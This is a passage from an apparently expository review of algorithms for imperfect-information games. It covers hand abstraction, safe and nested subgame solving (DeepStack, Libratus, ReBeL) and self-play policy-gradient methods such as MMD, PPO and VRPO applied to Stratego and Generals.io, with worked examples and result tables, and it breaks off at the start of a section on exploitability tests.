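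Suppose one advisor bets 90% of the time and another bets 40%. A hand with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on these advisors bets 75% of the time, and a hand with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 bets 70%. Ordinary buckets would have to give the two hands either the same policy or completely separate ones. After each iteration, the algorithm divides a hand's regrets among the advisors according to the same weights. The solver computes the weights as needed, using a neural network trained to predict how often hands win, tie and lose, so it doesn't have to store them for every hand.

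Fu and colleagues tested Embedding CFR on a simplified hold'em with 40 cards and three betting rounds. They allowed 225 advisors in the second round and 396 in the third, about a tenth of the 2,250 and 3,957 hand classes they count as distinct. They compared it with three clustering methods that had the same number of buckets, including one used for the poker program Libratus. After 1,024 iterations, Embedding CFR had clearly lower exploitability than all three, which were close to one another. The paper shows this in graphs and doesn't state the final values.

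The comparison counts advisors and buckets but leaves out the memory for the neural network. Fu and colleagues report that each run took about 34 days on 32 processor threads. Their proof covers only the regret of one advisor acting alone, so the method has no proven bound on exploitability in the full game.

*Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5.5, to decide which properties of a hand matter. The model reads a description of the game and proposes several features, such as how likely a hand is to improve or how easily a later card could beat it. For each feature, it describes what scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 mean, then scores every hand on that scale. Ordinary code removes redundant features and clusters the hands into buckets. CFR then solves the resulting game, so the language model never chooses a poker action.

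Li and Huang tested this on two late positions from Libratus matches, with one shared card still to come. The baseline grouped hands by their average chance of winning. Exploitability is a fraction of the pot, averaged over ten runs for the language model's features:

| Buckets | Position 1: features | Position 1: baseline | Position 2: features | Position 2: baseline | Average ratio to baseline |
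|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0437 | 0.0335 | 0.1359 | 0.1088 | 1.28 |
| 50 | 0.0142 | 0.0192 | 0.0483 | 0.0592 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0098 | 0.0102 | 0.0256 | 0.38 |

The language model's features did worse than the baseline with 20 buckets, but with 100 they reduced exploitability by about 62% and beat the baseline in all 20 runs. More buckets make it possible to separate hands that have the same average strength but different prospects.

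However, a conventional method that also measures how much a hand's strength depends on the next card does better than the baseline. With 50 buckets, its exploitabilities were 0.0053 and 0.0254, at most about half those of the language model's features. This method needs code that can evaluate poker hands, while the language model needs only a description of the game.

Exploitability depended heavily on which language model supplied the features. With 100 buckets, it was 1.07 and 1.36 times the baseline's in the two positions with features from Llama-3.3-70B, and 1.96 and 3.70 times the baseline's with features from Qwen-2.5-32B.

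GPT-5.5 could have learned useful poker features from its training data, so Li and Huang also invented a betting game about rovers crossing different terrain. GPT-5.5's features again beat a one-number ranking, with exploitability 0.92 times the ranking's with five buckets and 0.66 times with thirty. They did about as well as a method that also measured how much a rover's performance varied with terrain.

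## Can solving during play repair those errors?

Solving during play can largely repair those errors. An abstraction is coarse because it has to cover the whole game in advance. Once a hand is under way, most of the game can no longer happen, so a program can model the rest in much more detail and solve that. This is called subgame solving, and the coarse policy computed beforehand is called the blueprint.

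Chess programs have always searched forward from the current position and ignored the rest of the game. In games with hidden information, this method can give the wrong answer even if the program perfectly solves the part it searches.

### The coin game

In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a simple game to show the problem. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can sell the coin, which on average earns $0.50 if it landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. Otherwise player 1 plays on, and player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

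Suppose player 2 guesses heads with probability $q$. Playing on then earns player 1 an average of $1-2q$ with heads and $2q-1$ with tails. Player 1 picks the better option in each case, for an overall average of

$$\tfrac12\big[\max(0.5,\;1-2q)+\max(-0.5,\;2q-1)\big]$$

If player 2 always guesses heads, player 1 sells heads, plays on with tails and averages $0.75. If player 2 always guesses tails, player 1 averages $0.25. Player 2's best policy is to guess heads 25% of the time ($q=1/4$) and tails 75% of the time. Player 1 then expects at most $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails, which averages to zero. Player 2 can't do better than that, because player 1 can always break even by selling every coin.

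Now swap the sale prices, so that selling heads loses $0.50 and selling tails earns $0.50. The guessing part of the game is exactly the same as before, but the average becomes

$$\tfrac12\big[\max(-0.5,\;1-2q)+\max(0.5,\;2q-1)\big]$$

which is zero only at $q=3/4$. Player 2 should now guess heads 75% of the time. Someone who kept guessing heads 25% of the time would lose $0.50 per game on average. When player 2 has to guess, player 1 has already decided not to sell, yet the right guess still depends on what a sale would have earned.

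### Unsafe and safe solving

A natural fix is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the blueprint has player 1 play on with three quarters of heads and half of tails. When player 2 has to guess, the coin is therefore heads with probability

$$\frac{3/4}{3/4+1/2}=60\%$$

and the best reply is to guess heads every time. An opponent who expects this will sell every heads and play on with every tails, for $0.75 per game. The blueprint for player 2 was already poor. It guessed heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise simply gave up the dollar. But it lost only $0.50 per game to a best response, so solving the subgame made things worse. This method is called unsafe subgame solving.

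Burch, Johanson and Bowling published a safe alternative in 2014. At the start of the subgame, it lets the opponent choose between entering and taking a fixed payoff. For each possible holding, this payoff equals the most the opponent could have earned in the subgame with that holding against the blueprint. In the coin game, the payoffs are $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. Player 2 solves the subgame with this added choice and uses the resulting policy from then on.

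Player 2 could always go back to the blueprint, which would hold every holding to its fixed payoff. An equilibrium policy must do at least as well, so no holding is worth more in the subgame than before. Nothing outside the subgame has changed either, so a best response to the whole policy can't earn more than it did against the blueprint. For the coin game, if player 2 never gives up, the conditions are

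$$1-2q\le 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2q-1\le \tfrac12$$

which allow any $q$ from 1/2 to 3/4. But the blueprint also meets the conditions, so a solver might return it unchanged, even though giving up the dollar is never a good idea.

Maxmargin avoids this by maximizing the smallest improvement across the opponent's holdings, which gives $q=5/8$. Brown and Sandholm's refinement, reach solving, also considers what the opponent gave up by entering the subgame. Player 1 could have sold heads for $0.50, so player 2 can let heads earn up to $0.50 in the subgame without giving player 1 a reason to play on instead of selling. This widens the allowed range of $q$ to between 1/4 and 3/4, and maximizing the smallest improvement now gives $q=1/2$.

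| Player 2's policy | Player 1's best result with heads | With tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe: always heads | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Maxmargin: heads 5/8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Maxmargin with reach: heads 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Optimal: heads 1/4 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof covers two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall. It also needs the following:

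- The fixed payoffs must be at least what a best response could earn against the blueprint in the real game, not just in the abstract one.
- The player must really have followed the blueprint up to that point, because the solver uses it to work out how likely the player is to hold each hand.
- The subgame must include every position consistent with what both players have seen, and every action the opponent could take from there.
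- The solver must get close to an equilibrium of the enlarged game.
- If the program would solve several subgames in this way, it can't count the same earlier mistake by the opponent in full in each of them.

Even then, the new policy is only guaranteed to be no more exploitable than the blueprint, so a safe solution can still be highly exploitable if the blueprint is.

The strict version also tends to be too cautious in practice, so programs often replace the fixed payoffs with estimates of what each holding would earn if both sides played well. Brown and Sandholm prove that if every estimate is within $\Delta$ of the right value, maxmargin solving gives a policy whose exploitability is at most $2\Delta$ above the lowest achievable by changing only the subgames. This bound is useful because a coarse abstraction can give good value estimates even when its policy is bad. In a two-round version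 of hold'em, perfect play loses 37 mbb/g in the first seat. An abstraction with 0.02% of the full game's size produced a policy that could lose 112 mbb/g in that seat, but its estimate of the loss under perfect play was 35 mbb/g.

Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in reduced versions of no-limit hold'em, with few bet sizes and blueprints that merged hands into buckets. The table gives their results in mbb/g:

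| Method | Two rounds, 2,000 buckets | Two rounds, 30,000 buckets | Three rounds, 20,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 165.2 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 38.2 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Safe, original method | 101.7 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Safe, maxmargin | 77.9 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach solving with estimated values | 38.5 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving did well in two of these games but increased exploitability almost tenfold in the third. Strictly safe solving always helped, but often by much less. The method in the last row did about as well as unsafe solving or much better, although it gives up the strict guarantee.

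Solving during play also deals with unlisted bets. The program adds the real bet to the game and solves from there, instead of translating it into the nearest listed one, and does this again after every further unlisted bet. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving. They tested it in a two-round game where the opponent could bet three quarters of the pot, a size missing from the program's abstraction. Exploitability was 1,465 mbb/g with the pseudo-harmonic translation rule from the previous section and 119 mbb/g with nested solving.

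*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) addresses the caution of safe methods. The enlarged game usually has many equilibria that look equally good within it but differ greatly in exploitability once they become part of the full policy. The paper's remedy, similar to the one for Guess-the-Ace, is to make the opponent enter the subgame with every holding at least occasionally, in proportion to how often the blueprint would get there with it. In Leduc hold'em and two other small games, this never made the policy more exploitable than ordinary safe solving did, and it sometimes cut exploitability by more than half. Combined with the original safe method, it performed about as well as unsafe solving while keeping the guarantee. It hasn't yet been tried in full hold'em.

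### DeepStack

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) replaced the complete blueprint with a program that solves again at every decision and keeps only two lists between decisions. One gives the probability that DeepStack would hold each possible hand, given how it has played. The other gives a limit on what the opponent should be able to earn with each hand. DeepStack uses these lists to solve the next part of the game, picks an action from the resulting policy, updates both lists and discards the policy. The opponent's actions don't change either list, so DeepStack doesn't need to translate unusual bets.

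Solving to the end of the hand would take too long, so in the first two betting rounds DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the round and uses a neural network to estimate what follows. The value of a poker hand depends on how likely each player is to hold each possible hand at that point, and these probabilities change with every iteration of CFR. The network therefore takes both players' hand probabilities as input and returns a value for every hand, whereas in chess the estimate can be one number per position. Moravčík and colleagues trained the network mainly on 11 million randomly generated poker situations that they had solved approximately.

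They prove that if the network's errors are always below $\epsilon$ and each solve runs $T$ iterations of CFR, exploitability is below

$$k_1\epsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt T}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the game. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, and they acknowledge that this voids the theorem.

DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries in late 2016. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, with prizes for the top three, but only 11 finished. Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/g (95% confidence interval). Subtracting the estimated effects of luck in the cards and in DeepStack's own random choices changed this to 486 ± 40. DeepStack was ahead of all 11 players who finished, but its lead over the best of them, 70 ± 119, was not statistically significant. Libratus's creators, who built a rival program, pointed out that most of these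 professionals did not specialize in two-player no-limit hold'em.

The team also ran local best response, the test that had won over 3,000 mbb/g from abstraction-based programs. It lost to DeepStack by more than 350 mbb/g in every setting they tried. However, local best response gives only a lower bound on what a program can lose, so the result doesn't put an upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability. Because the test ignores later bets, it could easily miss a weakness that takes several bets to exploit. Moravčík and colleagues conclude only that finding DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

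### Libratus

Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, kept a large blueprint. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes its three parts. The blueprint didn't merge any hands in the first two betting rounds, and Libratus mostly followed it there. From the third round on, Libratus used nested solving and considered every hand separately. Overnight, a third module selected three of the opponents' first-round bet sizes, based on how often they were used and how far they were from the sizes in the blueprint, and tried to compute responses to add to the blueprint. The module didn't model the opponents' mistakes, so most of these repairs should hold up against any opponent.

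In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. The match lasted 20 days and had a $200,000 prize pool. To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers dealt each hand twice, with Libratus getting one player's cards in one match-up and the opposing cards in the other. The humans could work together, and every evening they could study all the day's hands, including those Libratus had folded. They used this to look for weak bet sizes. Libratus still won by 147 mbb/g, with a p-value of 0.0002 if we treat the hands as independent.

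Tests against Baby Tartanian8, the best competition program of 2016, suggest that Libratus's advantage came mostly from solving during play. Its raw blueprint lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/g, while the version with full nested solving won by 63 ± 28 (95% intervals). However, Libratus didn't have a strict safety guarantee either. It relied on estimated values, and when play first reached the third round, it solved the subgame once with the unsafe method. It also used 50 supercomputer nodes for each game in progress.

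### ReBeL and public beliefs

DeepStack learned its values from random situations, many of which would never come up in good play. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) presents ReBeL, which instead learns from situations that arise in self-play.

They explain the idea with a game in which each of two players gets one card from a deck of 52. In a second version, neither player looks at their card. On each turn, the player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with every possible card, and a referee who can see the real card picks the action accordingly. Both players then use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each card in each hand. The two versions are strategically the same, but in the second neither player has private information. Each position in it, called a public belief state,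 consists of the public events plus 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. In a two-player zero-sum game, a public belief state has a single value, as a chess position does, so a program can learn these values and use them to search ahead.

A real opponent doesn't announce a policy, which brings back the problem of unsafe solving. For example, in rock-paper-scissors with double stakes whenever someone throws scissors, each player's equilibrium strategy is to throw rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. If a solver slightly overestimates how often player 1 throws rock, player 2's calculated best reply is to throw paper every time, which loses to scissors. ReBeL therefore stops its solver at a random iteration and uses the beliefs from that iteration. It may still settle on paper in one game, but across many random stopping points its choices average out to nearly the equilibrium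 frequencies. Brown and colleagues prove that this approximates an equilibrium if the learned values are accurate enough. They also note that all earlier programs that searched during play did so at least partly unsafely.

ReBeL played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had done best of the four humans against Libratus. The table converts the standard deviations that Brown and colleagues give for Libratus and ReBeL to approximate 95% intervals:

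| Program | Opponents | Hands | Margin (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 486 ± 40 |
| Libratus | 4 specialists | 120,000 | 147 ± 76 |
| ReBeL | 1 specialist | 7,500 | 165 ± 135 |

These margins don't rank the programs, since the opponents were different. Libratus beat Kim by only 29 mbb/g, but luck could easily account for the gap between that and ReBeL's result. Against Baby Tartanian8, ReBeL won by just 9 mbb/g, far less than Libratus did. Local best response lost to ReBeL by 881 mbb/g, but this again doesn't limit how much a better opponent could win. Brown and colleagues could measure exploitability only in smaller games. In a version of hold'em without betting in the first two rounds, ReBeL was about as exploitable as the strategy produced by 125 iterations of CFR on that whole game.

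Newer programs that solve during play have followed all three. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) presented a strong poker program that needed only 16 gigabytes of memory. Pluribus extended search to poker with more than two players, Student of Games combined ideas from DeepStack with methods for chess and Go, and the commercial GTO Wizard AI has beaten the abstraction-based Slumbot. A 2026 solver by Li and Huang runs on a desktop machine and, in the same amount of time, reached about a seventh of the exploitability of a well-known open-source solver.

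### The cost of hidden information

Hold'em suits these methods because each player has only 1,326 possible hands. A public belief state for two players therefore needs at most 2,652 probabilities, plus the shared cards and the pot.

The list has to include hands that one of the players knows to be impossible. Brown and colleagues give an example in which two players each roll one visible die and one hidden die. Each player knows their own hidden die, so they consider only six combinations possible. But each player's actions depend on what they think the other believes about their own hidden die, so the list has to cover all 36 combinations of the two hidden dice.

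The number of probabilities grows in proportion to the number of hidden states each player could have. Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so storing one player's beliefs at four bytes per probability would take about 4 × 10²¹ terabytes, and the solver would need new values for every arrangement on each iteration. Faster hardware won't make computation on this scale practical. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes the same obstacle in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game where a battle starts with about 2¹⁰¹ (2.5 × 10³⁰) possible hidden states.

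Some newer programs reduce the list instead. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), which plays competitive Pokémon, assumes that the opponent knows its hidden choices, so it tracks beliefs only about the opponent's. This makes its play cautious, but it can't take advantage of anything the opponent doesn't know. Obscuro, the program in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), avoids enumerating every possibility consistent with public information. It reached superhuman strength on ordinary hardware in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. It still stores every position consistent with its own observations, which is feasible only because that set stays fairly small. Search has also become feasible in Stratego, where Ataraxos, the program in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), combined it with neural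 self-play and beat the most decorated human player.

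## Can neural networks trained by self-play replace solvers?

Ataraxos, the Stratego program from the previous section, learned mainly by self-play. A neural network played both sides of millions of games, and training raised the probability of the moves that led to wins. The network takes what a player has seen as input and outputs a probability for every legal action, so nobody has to store a table of information sets.

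Networks are still far less accurate than solvers in games small enough for a solver. In some much larger games, networks now beat the best human players, but nobody knows how much they could lose to a worst-case opponent.

### Why plain self-play goes in circles

Matching pennies is a very small game that shows the problem. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Let $a$ be player 1's probability of heads minus the probability of tails, and let $b$ be the same for player 2. Player 1's expected payoff is $ab$, and in equilibrium both numbers are zero. Suppose that after each round, both players take a small step of size $\eta$ in the direction that would have raised their own payoff:

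$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\eta b_t,\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t-\eta a_t$$

Player 1 moves towards the side player 2 favors, and player 2 moves away from the side player 1 favors. Squaring both equations and adding them gives

$$a_{t+1}^2+b_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(a_t^2+b_t^2)$$

so every step takes the policies further from equilibrium. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows by 0.5% per step, or a hundredfold in about 930 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it.

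Some learning algorithms can't represent the correct strategy when it requires randomizing, because they learn a value for each action and always take the one with the highest value.

CFR's policies circle too, as the bluffing rates in Kuhn poker did, but CFR outputs their average. To get the average with neural networks, a method must either train a second network to learn it or keep a collection of old networks to choose from. Three of the four approaches below do one of these, and the fourth tries to stop the circling.

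### Best responses to earlier policies

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, computes a best response to the average of the opponent's earlier policies instead of the latest one. The average is over realization plans, so playing it is equivalent to picking one earlier policy at random before each game and following it throughout. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of the average policy goes to zero with more iterations.

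Fictitious play, a form of self-play, can approach an equilibrium, but slowly. Rudolph and colleagues ran it with exact best responses on four board games with hidden moves. After 512 iterations, its strategies were between 60 and 580 times as exploitable as those of CFR+ in three of the games. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP, 2016) replaces the exact calculations with two networks. One learns a best response by reinforcement learning, and the other learns to imitate the player's past best responses.

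Double oracle (2003) also collects best responses, but it chooses how to mix them. It builds a table of how the collected policies do against each other, finds an equilibrium of that table, and adds a best response to the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection starts with only rock, the first addition is paper. The equilibrium of the two-policy table is to always throw paper, so the next addition is scissors. The table now contains the whole game, so its equilibrium is also the game's equilibrium.

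Until then, the mixture is safe only against policies already in the collection. An abstract game that leaves out some of the opponent's actions has the same weakness. Large games may need a very large collection, and in the neural version, policy-space response oracles (PSRO, 2017), each addition takes a lot of computation because every best response requires a complete reinforcement learning run. AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019, used a related method, training against a "league" of opponents.

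### CFR with networks instead of tables

Deep CFR (2019) trains a network to predict the total regret for each action at any information set. Regret matching turns these predictions into a policy, and a second network learns the average policy.

The most effective version tries every action at the player's own decisions, which requires a simulator that can return to earlier positions. Without one, the program gets the result of only one action per decision and has to divide the payoff by the probability of sampling that line of play. The payoff from a line that comes up once in a thousand games is then multiplied by a thousand, which makes the training data very noisy. A later method, DREAM, reduces the noise with a network that estimates the value of the actions not taken. ESCHER (2023) avoids the division by using a fixed sampling policy, but it needs very accurate value estimates.

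These methods mostly imitate the original CFR, although CFR+ and its discounted successors are much faster when regrets are stored in tables. The faster variants are hard to adapt because Deep CFR refits its network to stored samples from all earlier iterations. This works when the total regret is a simple sum, but not when the algorithm resets negative totals to zero along the way. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li et al., 2025) instead trains each new network on the previous network's prediction, reset to zero if negative and slightly discounted, plus the newly sampled regret. It also stops weighting regrets by the opponent's probability of reaching the information set, because these weights can differ by orders of magnitude and are hard for a network to learn.

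Their two algorithms reduced exploitability faster than Deep CFR and DREAM in most of the eight benchmark games. In flop hold'em, a larger poker game, the test measured average winnings against five rule-based opponents rather than exploitability. The two algorithms won 11.6 and 11.3 chips on average, while DREAM lost 2.0 and Deep CFR lost 7.8.

Xu and colleagues also tested two policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy's probabilities to raise its expected payoff. Both did well in Kuhn poker and poorly in more complex games. Results like these had convinced many researchers that games with hidden information require specialized algorithms. However, both methods date from 2018, and Xu and colleagues didn't test the newer ones described next.

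### Magnetic mirror descent

In 2023 Samuel Sokota and colleagues published a policy-gradient method that performed about as well as CFR on small games and doesn't need averaging. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) chooses the next policy at a decision by

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\sum_a\pi(a)\,q(a)\;-\;\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)\;-\;\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

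- The first term is the expected payoff, where $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$. Alone, it would put all the probability on the best action.
- The second term pulls the policy towards a fixed policy $\rho$, the "magnet", which is often uniformly random. The strength of the pull is $\alpha$.
- The third term keeps the new policy close to the current one. A larger $\eta$ allows larger steps.

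The maximization has an explicit solution:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\Big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q(a)}\Big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

Matching pennies shows how this stops the spiral. To keep the algebra simple, replace both divergences with half the squared distance. Each step then also divides $a$ and $b$ by $1+\alpha\eta$, so the squared distance from equilibrium changes by a factor of

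$$\frac{1+\eta^2}{(1+\alpha\eta)^2}$$

With $\alpha=\eta=0.1$, the distance shrinks by 0.5% per step instead of growing by 0.5%. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=0.5$, the distance still grows because the steps are too large for such a weak pull.

The pull can also keep the policy away from equilibrium. The uniform magnet is the equilibrium in matching pennies, but not in most games. Suppose one action is worth 0.1 less than the only alternative. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a uniform magnet, the policy ends up playing the worse action 27% of the time. Training programs therefore usually start with a strong pull and weaken it over time.

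### Seven thousand training runs

Rudolph and colleagues noticed that ordinary policy-gradient methods already do something similar. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm from 2017, raises expected payoff, gives a bonus for randomness, and limits how far each update can change the policy. They suspected PPO had failed in earlier comparisons mainly because of poor settings.

They tested this on five games with millions of information sets. In liar's dice, players bid on the total number of dice showing some face, but see only their own dice. Phantom tic-tac-toe and dark Hex hide each player's moves from the other, so players must try a cell to find out whether their opponent has taken it. Each also has an "abrupt" version, in which a player who tries a taken cell loses the turn.

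| Game | Information sets (millions) | Value to player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 | 0.018 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 | 0.550 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 6.1 | 1.000 |
| Abrupt dark Hex, 3×3 | 27.3 | 0.384 |

A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so an agent that always loses to a best response has an exploitability of 1. New code based on the sequence form computed exact exploitability in under two minutes.

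The study compared NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD (the method behind DeepNash) with three general policy-gradient methods: PPO, MMD and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO. It ran each method with 50 randomly chosen settings, three times per setting on every game, for 10 million steps per run. It then ran the five best settings for each method and game ten more times with new random seeds, bringing the total to 7,000 runs.

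The three general methods did best, and about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but were usually worse, and ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO sometimes found an equilibrium in dark Hex, where player 1 can force a win without randomizing, but otherwise it did badly. In each of the four board games, about nine in ten of PSRO's settings had exploitability above 0.72, and training each best response for longer didn't help. In a separate check, MMD reached an approximate exploitability of 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex.

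The settings seem to explain much of PPO's earlier reputation. The best results came with a randomness bonus of 0.05 to 0.2, while seven popular software libraries use 0.01 or less by default.

Solvers remain far ahead in games of this size. Discounted CFR brought all four board games to an exploitability of about 0.001 or less in 512 iterations. Unlike the networks, it had the rules and could go through the whole game.

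### What carries over to larger games

In three of these five benchmarks, as in large games, a run of 10 million steps can't visit every information set even once, so the network has to generalize. Leduc hold'em, the usual benchmark, is small enough that the network can revisit the same few hundred situations until it gets them right.

But four of the five games are closely related, and all five end in far fewer moves than Stratego. The ranking also varied between the five games, so it could change in larger ones. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original forms of NFSP and PSRO, which have dozens of successors, and didn't include the new CFR methods of Xu and colleagues. Preliminary runs suggested that every method was still improving after 10 million steps.

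The tuning may also be biased, because Sokota co-wrote both the MMD paper and the comparison. Rudolph and colleagues ask readers to scrutinize how they tuned methods they expected to lose, and they published all the runs. They say their results support the hypothesis but don't establish it. But the study shows that PPO belongs in future comparisons, including those in network security and language-model red-teaming, where researchers have used the more specialized methods.

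### A noisy training signal

Another problem with standard PPO became known in May 2026. PPO decides whether to make an action more likely by estimating the action's advantage, which is how much better it does than the policy's average at that point. The usual estimator, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), adds up how much better or worse each later step went than a value network predicted.

In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) use matching pennies to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose player 1 shows heads and player 2 responds with a fair coin flip. The true advantage of heads is zero, but if GAE counts later steps in full, its estimate is +1 or −1 depending on the flip. The estimates are right on average but noisy, even if the value network is perfect. This noise fades in a game without hidden information as the policies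 stop randomizing, but it persists when equilibrium play is random.

They fix this by learning a value for each action and averaging over what player 2 might have done, which here gives ½(+1) + ½(−1) = 0. They call the resulting version of PPO variance-reduced policy optimization (VRPO). VRPO takes 4% to 9% more time per iteration. The table compares its exact exploitability with that of the best of four baselines: MMD, PPG and two versions of PPO.

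| Game | Baseline, default settings | VRPO, default settings | Baseline, best regularization | VRPO, best regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt dark Hex | 0.124 | 0.079 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.117 | 0.090 | 0.103 | 0.089 |
| Liar's dice | 0.111 | 0.092 | 0.102 | 0.099 |

With the default settings, VRPO's policies were 17% to 36% less exploitable. When each method uses its best regularization strength, the advantage falls to between 3% and 14%, and the difference in liar's dice is within the margin of error. So the estimator adds noise, but tuning makes up for much of it. In abrupt dark Hex, VRPO's policies are still about 80 times as exploitable as those from Discounted CFR.

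VRPO also learned no-limit hold'em in 63 hours on four GPUs. It beat the 2022 version of Slumbot by 33 ± 19 mbb/g over a million hands, without searching during play. This result is weak evidence of how much VRPO could lose to the right opponent, since the 2016 version of Slumbot could lose more than 3,000 mbb/g to one.

### Ataraxos

Stratego is far too large for exact exploitability calculations, so the evidence comes from matches. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* describes how Ataraxos applies the idea behind MMD. One network arranges the 40 pieces and another moves them. Training starts with strong regularization and large updates, then reduces both in proportion, which the matching pennies example showed is necessary. In runs that weakened the regularization too quickly, the policy lost its randomness, stopped improving and was often easy to exploit.

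During search, Ataraxos uses a third network, trained on self-play games, to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. It samples from these predictions instead of listing every possible arrangement, plays out each candidate move up to 40 moves ahead, and averages the estimated results. It then applies one more MMD update to the current decision and draws its move from the updated policy. This takes about 1.3 seconds.

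Search raised the program's Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) from 2095 to 2218 when it included the term that keeps the updated policy close to the network's policy. Without that term, search lowered the rating to 1733, because it overfitted to quirks of the program's own network that other opponents don't share.

Training the newer Stratego program cost less than $8,000 and used 163 million games. DeepNash, the earlier program, used about 5.5 billion games at an estimated cost of $3 million to $4.5 million. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at the 2023 world championship.

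Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 per win and $50 per draw. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. At the 2025 world championship it won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

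In Barrage, a faster version with eight pieces per side, Niemeijer played 50 games against the network alone and lost narrowly, with 21 wins, 26 losses and 3 draws. He did worse in 50 more games against the version with search, with 14 wins, 31 losses and 5 draws, even though by then he knew a lot about its starting positions and style.

### The Generals.io agent

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand across a grid and try to capture the opponent's base. They see only their own cells and adjacent ones, and both move simultaneously every half second. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) uses an even simpler method than Ataraxos's. The agent trained only against its current self, using PPO with a randomness bonus and a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. It used no human games or search. The method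 omits MMD's penalty for moving away from the previous policy and relies on PPO's own limit on updates.

An untrained agent playing at random almost never finds the enemy base, so training began with the bases close together and gradually moved them apart. Training took seven days on four GPUs. The final agent uses a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand iterations. After the early stages of training, this averaged network was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one. Straka and colleagues suggest that it retains the ability to handle opponents that the latest network no longer faces, but they haven't tested this explanation separately.

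The agent played in the game's public rankings for two months with no changes. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and 70% of those against the highest-rated humans. Over a slightly longer period, it beat the two strongest humans 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

### What the matches say about the worst case

Both agents were evaluated by match results and ratings, not exploitability. If a Stratego win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a best response to Ataraxos would earn at least 0 per game, averaged over the two seats, because it does at least as well as equilibrium play. Niemeijer earned −0.7, so the match shows only that he was far from a best response. It puts no upper limit on what a better-prepared opponent could win.

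The repeated games are still some evidence, because strong players had time and reason to look for a reliable winning plan and didn't find one. But a person can try only a few ideas in 20 or even 256 games, while a program can play millions against a frozen copy of an agent. Researchers have used this method to train opponents that target a particular agent's weaknesses.

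## Does winning show that an agent is hard to exploit?

A winning record doesn't show that an agent is hard to exploit, and Leduc hold'em is small enough to measure how much such a record can miss. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, compared three tests on one agent for this game. They had trained the agent with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method. The table shows how much each opponent won from it, in chips per hand averaged over the two seats:

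| Opponent | Winnings | What the result proves |
|---|---|---|
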